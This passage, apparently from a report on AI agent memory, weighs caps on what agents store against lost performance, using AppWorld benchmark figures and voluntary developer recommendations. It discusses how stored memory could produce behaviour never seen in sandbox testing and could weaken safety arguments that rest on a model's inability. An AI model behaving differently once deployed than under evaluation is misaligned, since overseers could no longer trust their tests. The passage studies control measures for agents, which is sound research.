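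Both mechanisms depend on reliable forecasts, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that these may not be possible. Small differences in what an agent stores could grow into large differences in behaviour, or a rare sequence of inputs could trigger behaviour that never appeared in the sandbox. They propose gathering evidence from current systems to find out how often this happens.

The main objection to all such limits is that they remove useful work. On AppWorld's harder set of 417 tasks, the guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success from 60.4% to 72.9%. A company that deleted them would have an agent that repeats mistakes it had learned to avoid, and its developers might not think this worthwhile to reduce a risk that has little to do with shopping or email. The programmers interviewed for MemoSync also wanted their agents to retain reusable knowledge. The objection is weaker when a cap does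 not reduce performance, as with gpt-oss-120b, or when it saves money. DeepSeek-V3.2's token use rose by 78% with all 191 guidelines loaded, but by 27% with only 47.

Jayaram and colleagues also give a reason to think some caps are unnecessary. They found that guidelines mostly turned near misses into successes, and they expect memory to help little with tasks a model cannot do at all. The best set of guidelines raised gpt-oss-120b's completion rate on the hardest scenarios only from 4.8% to 9.5%. If this held generally, an inability argument would be safe whenever the fresh model failed by a wide margin. Tao and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this, because revised packages enabled GPT-6 Luna to do tasks it had never completed before. However, their agent could learn from reference solutions, whereas the AppWorld agent learned only from its own attempts and whether they succeeded.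 The value of a cap may therefore depend on how much feedback an agent gets in use, and an operator could restrict that feedback as well as the store.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe their recommendations as voluntary, so developers who consider these controls too burdensome can decline to adopt any of them. The researchers expect market and reputational pressure to persuade some developers but not all, and they leave how to connect the recommendations to regulation for future work.
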